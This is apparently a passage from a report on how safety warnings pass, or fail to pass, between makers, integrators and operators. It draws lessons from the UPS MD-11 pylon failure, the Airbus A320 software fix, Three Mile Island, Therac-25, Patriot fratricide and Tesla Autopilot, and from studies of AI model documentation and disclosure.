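On 4 November 2025, an MD-11 cargo jet belonging to UPS lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The three crew members and 12 people on the ground died. The engine hung from a structure called a pylon. A bolt through two metal lugs held the back of the pylon to the wing. A spherical bearing around the bolt, made of a steel ball inside a steel ring, spread the load across the lugs. Fatigue cracks started in a grease groove inside the ring and split the ring in two. The lugs then carried the load unevenly until both broke.

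Mechanics had been finding broken rings on other MD-11s for more than two decades. The table combines Aviation Week's chronology with the parts' ages from AVweb's *Guest Post*, an analysis by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka. A cycle is one takeoff and landing. Boeing bought the MD-11's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 and was responsible for the aircraft throughout this period.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
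|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | An operator found a broken ring and a bent lug after 8,515 cycles | Boeing |
| August 2007 | FedEx found a broken ring after 8,663 cycles | The FAA; Boeing approved the repair, apparently without learning of the break |
| September 2007 | A maintenance firm found a broken ring and a cracked lug after 6,058 cycles | Boeing, which told the FAA that this was not a safety issue |
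| May 2008 | Boeing sent a service letter about a broken ring, leaving out the cracked lug | Airlines |
| By early 2009 | Operators reported three more failures, one on a UPS aircraft and one with lug damage | Boeing |
| February 2011 | Boeing revised the letter, again leaving out lug damage | Airlines |
| 2014 | Boeing asked to delay the first advanced structural inspection from 19,900 to 29,260 cycles | The FAA, which agreed |
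| 2020–2022 | FedEx found three more broken rings | Neither Boeing nor the FAA learned of the last one |

Boeing's internal safety board had considered the September 2007 failure and decided it was "not a safety issue". It reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail, and that if one lug did break, the other would hold. It also expected mechanics to notice any problem, since they looked at the assembly every 30 months. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that information about the cracked lug never reached the formal review, and that the outcome might have been very different if it had.

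The 30-month interval was an assumption of use that did not hold at UPS. The company's programme called for visual inspections every 72 months, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, a report on the first day of the hearing. Mechanics had last inspected the aircraft's pylons in 2021, four years before the crash. UPS argues that a ring can break without moving far enough for anyone to see. If so, Boeing's reasoning had a second flaw, and a shorter interval might not have saved the aircraft.

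In the 2011 letter, Boeing told airlines about four broken rings on three aircraft and said that the failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition". According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, Boeing had responded by adding to the maintenance manual a check for rings protruding from the lugs, and by recommending a redesigned bearing without the groove for any aircraft whose bearing needed replacing. However, airlines could still fit the old design. Chris Hentz, a vice president of the firm that maintained UPS's MD-11s, noted that Boeing had contradicted itself by writing that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient but also that changes to the inspection of the bearing were warranted.

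UPS updated its manual but did not change its maintenance schedule. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026) reports that UPS said in its filing to the NTSB that Boeing had called the fault no danger to flight and had never added the new check to the maintenance planning document. UPS took this to mean that its existing checks were enough. According to Insurance Journal, UPS also said it heard nothing more from Boeing about bearing failures after 2011. NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) reports that David Springer, who oversees UPS's aircraft maintenance, testified that the letters made the problem sound "almost benign". He said UPS would have asked different questions if it had known about the damage to the lugs.

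The mechanics knew even less. When investigators asked one of them about the 2011 letter, the mechanic replied, "I have never heard of that until now." According to Hentz, UPS had asked the mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of a failed bearing.

Boeing replied that it had judged the risk on the information available in 2008, had recommended better inspections, and had left maintenance programmes to the airlines, which are responsible for developing them. UPS's defence also has weak points. One of the failures that prompted the revised letter was on a UPS aircraft, so the company had some evidence of its own. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, says that McDonnell Douglas described the same kind of failure as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. He says this raises questions about both Boeing's letter and how UPS acted on it (*A part that broke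 on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Neither Boeing nor the FAA had received reports of all ten earlier failures that investigators found. Airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither. FAA officials testified that their four reports, spread over several years, were too few to show a trend. Boeing did not routinely search the FAA's database for trends because it doubted the quality of the data, according to Air Data News' *NTSB questions why earlier MD-11 pylon failures did not prevent fatal UPS* (2026). Witnesses at the hearing said that reports used inconsistent names and codes for the same part, which made related failures harder to find.

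A shared list of failures could have changed the decision to delay the inspection. Boeing justified waiting until 29,260 cycles with a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's original certification. Yet the five earlier failures that Konopka lists all happened between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles, well before even the old limit. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so under the old limit a thorough inspection would have been due 1,143 cycles before the crash. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that Boeing sought the later limit so that airlines could do more of their major maintenance at once.

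All four points of failure appear in this case, though not equally. Airlines did not report some of their operating experience to Boeing, and Boeing did not understand the significance of what it received. Boeing then failed to tell airlines the most important fact, that broken bearings had damaged lugs. UPS less clearly failed to act on a warning, because it broadly followed the conclusion Boeing had given it. UPS's main failure was not passing the letter's contents on to the mechanics.

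Consultation might have exposed the mistake. If Boeing had been required to show its reasoning to the operators that had reported failures before it settled on the words "safety of flight", the operator with the cracked lug could have said that the damage did not stop at the bearing. This is speculation, and that operator might have accepted Boeing's analysis, as the FAA did. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In July 2026 Funk reported that its final report might not appear until the end of the year or early 2027.

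### The Airbus A320 flight computers

Later in November 2025, a warning reached the operators of thousands of aircraft within days. After studying a recent event on an A320, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It sent airlines an urgent message, called an Alert Operators Transmission, asking them to act immediately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. According to ch-aviation (2025), airlines had until 30 November to fix the affected computer on about 6,000 aircraft.

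Most airlines complied overnight. On newer aircraft, mechanics could reverse a recent software update between flights, in a few hours at most, but older aircraft needed new hardware. Wizz Air had finished by the morning of 29 November, and IndiGo had nearly finished its 200 or so affected aircraft. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, under 2% of the total. But the Colombian airline Avianca expected so much disruption that it stopped selling tickets for ten days.

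This counts as a success at all four points because Airbus learned of the event, sent a warning and made clear what airlines should do, and the airlines did it. Airbus asked for a specific action at once and the regulator set a deadline, whereas Boeing, in its MD-11 letters, reassured airlines and left the decision to them. The first Airbus message still needed some explanation. American Airlines initially counted about 340 affected aircraft, then reduced this to 209 after Airbus clarified which ones it meant. Had American been unable to ask, it would have spent time on about 130 aircraft that needed no repair.

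One success cannot show which of these features mattered most. The directive was binding, but the fix was also quick for most aircraft, and Airbus already knew what to do. Airlines might have responded more slowly to an equally strict order to remove every engine, which a close inspection of the MD-11's bearings requires. No one knows how many accidents the work prevented, if any. The fix was to restore older software, so the checks before the update's release had presumably missed the weakness. The integrator of an AI model could go back to older software in the same way only if the developer still offered the earlier version.

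### Limits of accident investigations as evidence

Accident files leave out most of the warnings that worked, and they are a biased sample of those that failed. Investigators study the cases that ended in disaster, and writers choose the best-documented of these. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Crashes are also very rare. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

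The A320 repair made the news because it disrupted travel, but nobody reports on an airline that reads a service letter, changes an inspection and finds a crack. Boeing's reports to the FAA give some idea of how many cases go unnoticed. According to Aviation Week, Boeing sends about 4,000 a year on aircraft in service. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives, leaving at least 1,900 that do not. Many of these will have been resolved another way or turned out to be harmless, but some may have resembled the MD-11 bearing.

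By these figures, if every potential safety issue led to a directive, airlines would receive 20 to 40 times as many as they do now, and engineers would have less time for each. Issuing a directive every time is therefore a poor lesson to draw from the UPS crash. The cracked lug looks decisive now because everyone knows which of those thousands of reports mattered. Before the crash, MD-11s had flown with broken rings for 23 years without losing an engine to this fault, which would have made Boeing's judgement look correct.

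Hindsight affects testimony too. UPS managers say they would have done more if Boeing had told them more, and Boeing says it acted on what it knew. Both have reasons to prefer their own version, since victims' families have hired lawyers. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, told the parties that they could not ask about fault or legal liability. This rule may make witnesses more open, but their companies still have an interest in the answers. Documents are more reliable, but Boeing no longer has its analysis of the first broken bearing, from 2002, so its representative could not explain why the company had treated some failures as reportable and others not.

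The inspections after the UPS crash came closer to a fair count because UPS checked all 26 of its remaining MD-11s, whether or not anyone suspected a fault. It found broken rings on three, although mechanics had been reporting nothing unusual in the fleet. A similar study of warnings would take a random sample of service letters, including those that led to nothing, and trace each one to the mechanics to find out what they had heard and what they did.

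## Accidents in nuclear power, medicine, air defence and driving

Four cases from other industries suggest that the silence and false reassurance behind the 737 MAX and MD-11 crashes also occur outside aviation. The cases are a reactor accident, a series of radiation overdoses, the shooting down of friendly aircraft, and crashes of partly automated cars. Communication about safety broke down at a different point in each, and only the cars used machine learning. Like the aviation crashes, these cases cannot show how often warnings fail.

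### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let out excess pressure, as it should have, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had gone out, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core overheated. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if they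 had left the pumps alone.

Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. There were no serious consequences, because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. In internal memos, Babcock & Wilcox engineers wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer recommended giving operators more precise instructions, but the Kemeny Commission found that this warning "fell between the cracks".

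Two people outside the company also saw the danger. In January 1978 an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. In April 1978 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis by one of its own engineers and waited nine months for a reply. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox told the utilities about the danger. Babcock & Wilcox also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

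The main failure was therefore that nobody sent the utility the warning, but the utility might not have used it well. A relief valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island itself a year earlier, and the utility had added the misleading light in response. The utility also misread Babcock & Wilcox's 1978 analysis of small leaks and copied the mistake into its emergency procedure. Reports from other plants went first to analysts with no nuclear background, then took months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on them.

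Babcock & Wilcox already had a legal duty to evaluate possible defects and report serious ones. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) treated the missing instructions as a defect and found that the company had never put the engineers' concern through its own procedure for such matters. The NRC counted 115 days of violation at $5,000 a day, or $575,000, but the law capped the penalty at $100,000. In its reply, Babcock & Wilcox (1980) denied all four charges. It paid the full $100,000, but only for two charges unrelated to operator instructions.

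Interviews in the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* help explain why the duty achieved so little. Before the accident, employees filed about 20 formal safety concerns a year, and one in five proved reportable. One engineer said he wanted documentation of a hazard before he filed a concern, to avoid wasting time. Another had suggested keeping quiet about two missing safety analyses, because telling the utility that ran Davis-Besse would amount to telling the NRC. These analyses concerned other matters, and the employees said they had seen no danger in either. Even so, the utility's duty to report to the NRC had given Babcock & Wilcox a reason not to talk to the utility.

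Babcock & Wilcox bore little of the loss. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.9 billion if the plant could be repaired. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reports that the owners sued the company for $4 billion but settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases. This was at most about 3.5% of the loss. The legal publisher ELR's *General Pub. Utils. Corp. v. United States* (1984) records that the owners also sued the NRC for failing to warn them, but an appeal court barred the claim. By the disclosure condition, a company that expected to lose $37 million would spend $1 million on a warning only if this cut the probability of the accident by more than 2.7 percentage points. But sending a page of instructions would have cost far less than $1 million. Unless the company feared the NRC's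 reaction, as its staff did over the missing analyses, money is a poor explanation for its silence. More likely, nobody there had clear responsibility for deciding what to do with the recommendation.

By 4 April 1979, a week after the accident, the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox had issued guidance to stop operators from interrupting the emergency cooling. Babcock & Wilcox also widened its definition of a safety concern to include anything that might have safety implications, set time limits for evaluating concerns, and required staff to invite the person who raised a concern to a meeting about it. The NRC found the new procedure better but asked for further changes. The nuclear industry began to share operating experience more systematically.

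### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong place, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

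The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this, but AECL left many of these checks on the Therac-25 to software. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-20's software had related faults, which nobody noticed until after the Therac-25 accidents because the hardware had prevented any injuries.

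There were only 11 Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. They gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

| Date of overdose | Hospital | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the beam could not have been wrongly spread |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Asked users to check the turntable by eye, without mentioning an injury, then modified its switches |
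| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Told the hospital in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Said that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no earlier accidents |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reported the accident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after the discovery of a software fault |
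| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Announced further changes in February |

AECL was wrong to say that there had been no other incidents. By February 1986 it had recalled the machine because of the Hamilton overdose, and the Marietta patient had sued the company three months earlier. FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents. This might explain why the person replying to Yakima did not know about the lawsuit, but not why AECL left out the Hamilton overdose.

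The false reassurance was arguably worse than silence, because it gave hospitals a reason to look for the cause outside the machine. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine overdosed a second patient.

The machine's operators had little chance of recognising an overdose. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. At Hamilton, the display showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as was normal, and kept doing so until the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads; a typical treatment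 is about 200.

Most users learned about the accidents by talking to one another, and they held their first group meeting in August 1986. At one user meeting, AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When users questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. If the figure had appeared only in a written notice, users might not have discovered that it did not refer to testing.

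Even so, talking was not enough to protect patients. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, and by the end of the year AECL had sent the agency three versions of a plan to correct the faults. Hospitals went on treating patients with the machine, and the second Yakima overdose came five months after the first users' meeting. It was February 1987 before the American and Canadian authorities asked AECL to tell customers to stop using it for routine treatment. The suspension lasted until August, while AECL worked on design changes that included hardware safeguards.

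The accidents also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers had to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to report them to anyone. A government study found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required health-care facilities to report incidents to both the manufacturer and the FDA. The technical lesson seems to have had a less lasting effect. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

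Leveson and Turner point out that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 rarely cause computer-related accidents, most of which begin with omissions in the requirements. The Therac-25 case is therefore a better guide to how information spreads after an accident than to what usually causes one.

### The Patriot missile system

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and missiles to defend against aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

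In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is far more likely to mistake one object for another, so the original guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. As with the electric motor discussed earlier, a component that suited one use relied on assumptions that did not hold in another.

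After Patriot units used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known dangers of automation and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. After the 2003 shootings, one of the lead technical investigators told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The main failure was that the Army did not act on his warning.

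In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the crews had their systems in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no target where the radar had placed one, and the missile hit the F-18 instead. Because the launchers had been put on standby, the routine order to ready them could now also make them fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

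Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements against supposed ballistic missiles hit friendly aircraft. The Air Force responded by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own. The Army later added checks to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed these changes but found that training was still too short and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software.

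*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the case to illustrate *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or may follow its incorrect advice. According to the report, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved the wrong target. Giving a person the final decision offered little protection because crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

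The Navy's Aegis system can do almost the same things as Patriot, including firing without human approval, but the Navy organises its crews differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the automation is on. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might not be working properly.

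The Navy's approach can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew missed this and reported a military aircraft that was descending. Patriot crews made a different mistake by trusting a system that was wrong. The comparison can show that training and staffing influence how people use automation, but it covers too few accidents, in different wars and kinds of unit, to show which approach is safer.

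### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla is both developer and integrator, and the driver is both operator and end user. Unlike an airline or a hospital, the driver has no training department or safety staff to interpret what Tesla says.

Many drivers overestimate what driver-assistance systems can do. Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla's marketing suggests its "Full Self-Driving Capability" might work without human intervention, although it is still a driver-assistance system. New features may arrive in a wireless update with written notes, and drivers can use them without training. Kahn and colleagues also cite studies in which drivers misused or misunderstood such systems after only a few journeys, or carried over trust from a more capable system to a less capable one.

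In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, had emailed colleagues that he became so comfortable with Autopilot on a test drive that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. He admitted that this was not a recommended use. Few people were better placed to know the system's limits, so ignorance cannot fully explain why drivers stop paying attention. His email also described, before the crash, the same kind of inattention that contributed to it.

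The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot features were reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These counts show that drivers often failed to act on the warnings they received, but not whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, which would require a comparison with similar journeys without it.

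In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers did not have to read the update's notes and could ignore some of the new safety features. NHTSA opened an investigation into the update in April 2024. When Kahn and colleagues published their report that November, it was still unclear how well the changes worked.

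### What these cases share with the aviation accidents

In several of these cases, a fault did no harm because of luck, and people took that outcome as evidence that the fault was harmless. Davis-Besse was running at low power when its valve stuck, and MD-11s flew for years with broken bearings before one lost an engine. The operators involved were best placed to know how much had depended on luck, but other operators did not hear from them.

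AECL's replies to hospitals, like Boeing's letters about the MD-11, gave customers a conclusion without the evidence they needed to question it. AECL said an overdose was impossible, and Boeing said a broken bearing did not endanger flight. Yakima could not know about Hamilton, just as UPS did not know about the cracked lug on another operator's aircraft. The claim of 2,700 hours of testing weakened quickly when users were able to ask what it was based on.

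Designers also relied on people to step in when the automation failed, without giving them the time or information to do so. The 737 MAX pilots had seconds to diagnose a system that most of them had never heard of. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, in a control room where one supervisor had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. The Army general who asked for Hawley's review described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better warnings would have helped the pilots and the reactor operators, who lacked an essential fact, but would have done less for a Patriot crew or a driver whose attention had faded over uneventful hours.

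### Whether a duty to consult would have changed the outcomes

Better communication looks most likely to have helped in the Therac-25 accidents. AECL attributed the Hamilton overdose to a faulty switch. If it had been required to present this explanation to all the hospitals before modifying the machine, the physicist at Marietta could have replied that a patient there had burns on her chest and back after a similar treatment. The two injuries would have been hard to dismiss, and four of the six overdoses were still to come. The hospitals might not have found the software fault, but they could have stopped using the machine or insisted on an independent safeguard. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended such a safeguard that September.

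A duty to consult would probably have made the accident at Three Mile Island less likely. The recommended instruction was short, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that the warning could have prevented the accident if heeded. Babcock & Wilcox would have had to discuss the Davis-Besse event with its other customers, including the utility whose relief valve stuck a few months later. However, that utility had already misread one of the company's analyses, so it would have needed a chance to ask questions as well as a letter.

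Consultation would probably have made less difference to the Patriot shootings. Hawley had already raised the problem with the right people. A duty to answer him in writing would have made the Army give its reasons, but might not have changed its mind. Asking the crews about the plan to keep launchers on standby might have prevented the second shooting, if someone had pointed out that switching the launchers to "ready" would now make them fire. But there was little time to ask in the middle of a war.

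Consulting millions of Autopilot drivers one by one would be impractical, and McNeill's email suggests that telling them more would not be enough. Tesla could have consulted NHTSA and specialists in human behaviour before release, and they might have persuaded it to monitor drivers more closely from the start. But the improvement would then have come from a change to the car's design.

There is also a good case that a duty to consult would have changed none of these outcomes. Companies consult only about dangers they recognise, and these companies often recognised none. AECL thought an overdose was impossible, and Boeing's safety board decided that a cracked lug was not a safety issue. Babcock & Wilcox already had a duty to evaluate and report defects, but its engineers' concern never entered that process. A stricter duty might also lead employees to write less down. One Babcock & Wilcox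 engineer told the NRC that its scrutiny of his year-old memo was "extremely demotivating".

Companies can also listen to an objection and do little about it. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation regulator told AECL to make the Therac-25 stop treatment completely after a dose-rate fault, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could resume this way from five to three. The physical interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients from similar software faults without anyone having to send, understand or act on a warning. On this view, regulators should spend their effort on physical safeguards and binding orders.

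This argument is strongest against a duty that depends on a company's own judgement of the danger. A duty could instead begin with an event that takes little judgement to recognise, such as a stuck valve or a report that a machine has burned a patient. Such events occurred at Davis-Besse and Marietta well before the later accidents. Physical safeguards, too, depend on somebody foreseeing the failure. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. Hospital physicists knew what a misdirected beam could do to a patient and could at least have asked where that number came from.

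## Field studies of how AI developers, integrators and users communicate

Accident files include few of the warnings that prevented accidents. Researchers therefore study what AI developers and integrators normally tell each other by interviewing and surveying them, and by examining the documents they publish and the code they write. Most of these studies cover general-purpose models and ordinary business software, and only a few involve systems that could injure someone. The studies as a whole are therefore better evidence of everyday habits than of what causes accidents.

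### Surveys and interviews

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and 95 who build software with such models. The first group are roughly the developers and the second the integrators, although 60% of the first group also described themselves as integrators. When asked for their top three worries about reusing a model, 32% of the integrators chose incomplete or unclear documentation, compared with 18% of the developers. The integrators' most common worry, chosen by 42%, was that a model would not perform as well as its developer claimed.

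Only 22% of the developers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. About two-thirds said that time pressure always or often stopped them, and about two in five blamed the technical complexity of recording everything. About one in eight often cited competitive concerns. For these developers, the main part of *c* in the disclosure condition is therefore staff time rather than lost sales. Most of them publish only one to five models a year, and a company that sells its model has more to lose from disclosure. People may also find it easier to admit to being busy than to withholding information.

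Integrators can miss information even when the developer has written it down. Ajibode and colleagues asked developers and integrators where 20 kinds of information belong, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of them. 65% of developers put test results in the README file, a project's general introduction, while 38% of integrators expected them in the *model card*, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Hugging Face displays the README file as the model card, so some of these people may have meant the same page. But the two groups also disagreed about training settings, which 68% of developers put in the README file and 42% of integrators expected in a separate configuration file.

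When information is missing, integrators search other websites, run small tests, ask other users or choose another model. One integrator said that if doubts remained, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". This is a sensible precaution, but the developer may never learn why the integrator avoided the model.

Developers and integrators in the survey also described how they would find out which of their own products a flaw in an underlying model had affected. Both groups relied more on testing their products than on tracing which model came from which. Only 28% of developers and 31% of integrators had traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent. A warning about a faulty base model may therefore not reach people who do not know they are using it.

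Ajibode and colleagues invited 697 developers, of whom 7% replied, and 1,838 integrators, of whom 5% replied. Those who replied may care more about documentation than those who did not.

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied the safety-critical software that lets a car detect and track what is around it. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly in the Swedish car industry. The practitioners came from several levels of the supply chain, including firms that label training data. They described requirements that changed faster than anyone could document and retest them. For instance, a new camera may have a different resolution or field of view, and the model that combines its images with radar then needs recalibrating. If the new figures do not reach the people who maintain the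 design and test documents, the model and the sensor may no longer match. Software updates cause the same problem. One interviewee said that "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software." This fits the theory that the parties' mental models diverge whenever one of them changes something. The 16 interviews are evidence of how the backlog of documentation and retesting builds up, but not of how many cars it affects.

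Firms that build on general-purpose models must also decide what counts as a good answer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners in fields including healthcare and law, notes that this means judging qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define. A developer's general test scores are of limited help with this. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) said that organisations struggled to choose outside models they could trust, and often relied on company agreements and internal checks.

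In an earlier study, *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (2021), Piorkowski, Park and colleagues interviewed only developers, three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, over ten sessions. The four built AI applications and handed them over to other IBM teams. They worried that those teams lacked data science expertise, so they gave informal lessons and held regular meetings, which also built trust. Piorkowski and colleagues recommended studying the people developers communicate with, as Ajibode and colleagues have since done for a different kind of relationship. The IBM developers could meet the people who would maintain their work, but someone who publishes a model for anyone to download usually cannot, so the documentation has to explain more.

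### Audits of model documentation

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, which anyone can download and run. As of 11 January 2026, 498 of them had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested the model or when it had failed. An integrator can hardly enter such a warning in a hazard log, because it doesn't identify a hazard that a particular control could address.

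Popular models did not have better documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords a model's documentation contained, while who developed the model mattered much more. So demand from integrators alone does not seem to improve documentation. Counting keywords is a crude measure, though, since documentation can contain the word "security" many times without any useful information about it.

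Integrators who compare models also have to deal with inconsistent headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 model cards and the documentation of five leading models, found usage information under 97 different labels. Much of what integrators want to know is more basic than safety. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) catalogued 115 information and documentation problems that developers had when reusing models. Of these, 61 were questions about how to do something and 26 concerned missing or inaccurate guides. One example came from MedCAT, which extracts medical terms from health records.

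### What leading laboratories disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information, but the fall exaggerates any decline in openness because the 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter and added new companies.

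The table gives the average scores in seven areas that matter to integrators.

| Area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for integrators to use, and advice on responsible use | 75% |
| Permitted and prohibited uses, and how the company enforces them | 69% |
| Release, including versions and change logs | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reports and user feedback | 43% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 37% |
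| Risks and the results of risk tests | 32% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |

Companies were much more open about what customers may do with a model than about how it might go wrong. All 13 published a list of permitted and prohibited uses, but such a list is no substitute for an assumption of use. A hospital that reads "Do not use this model for diagnosis" would still need a statement such as "accuracy falls on handwritten notes" to know when to expect mistakes in a permitted use.

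Laboratories often publish their safety test results at release in a *system card*, which is longer than most model cards. But only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested their main model for risks before release and published the results with it. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so integrators cannot easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

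All 13 companies published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no protocol for numbering and withdrawing versions. Wan and colleagues warn that integrators may then struggle to understand what has changed or make sure they are using the right version.

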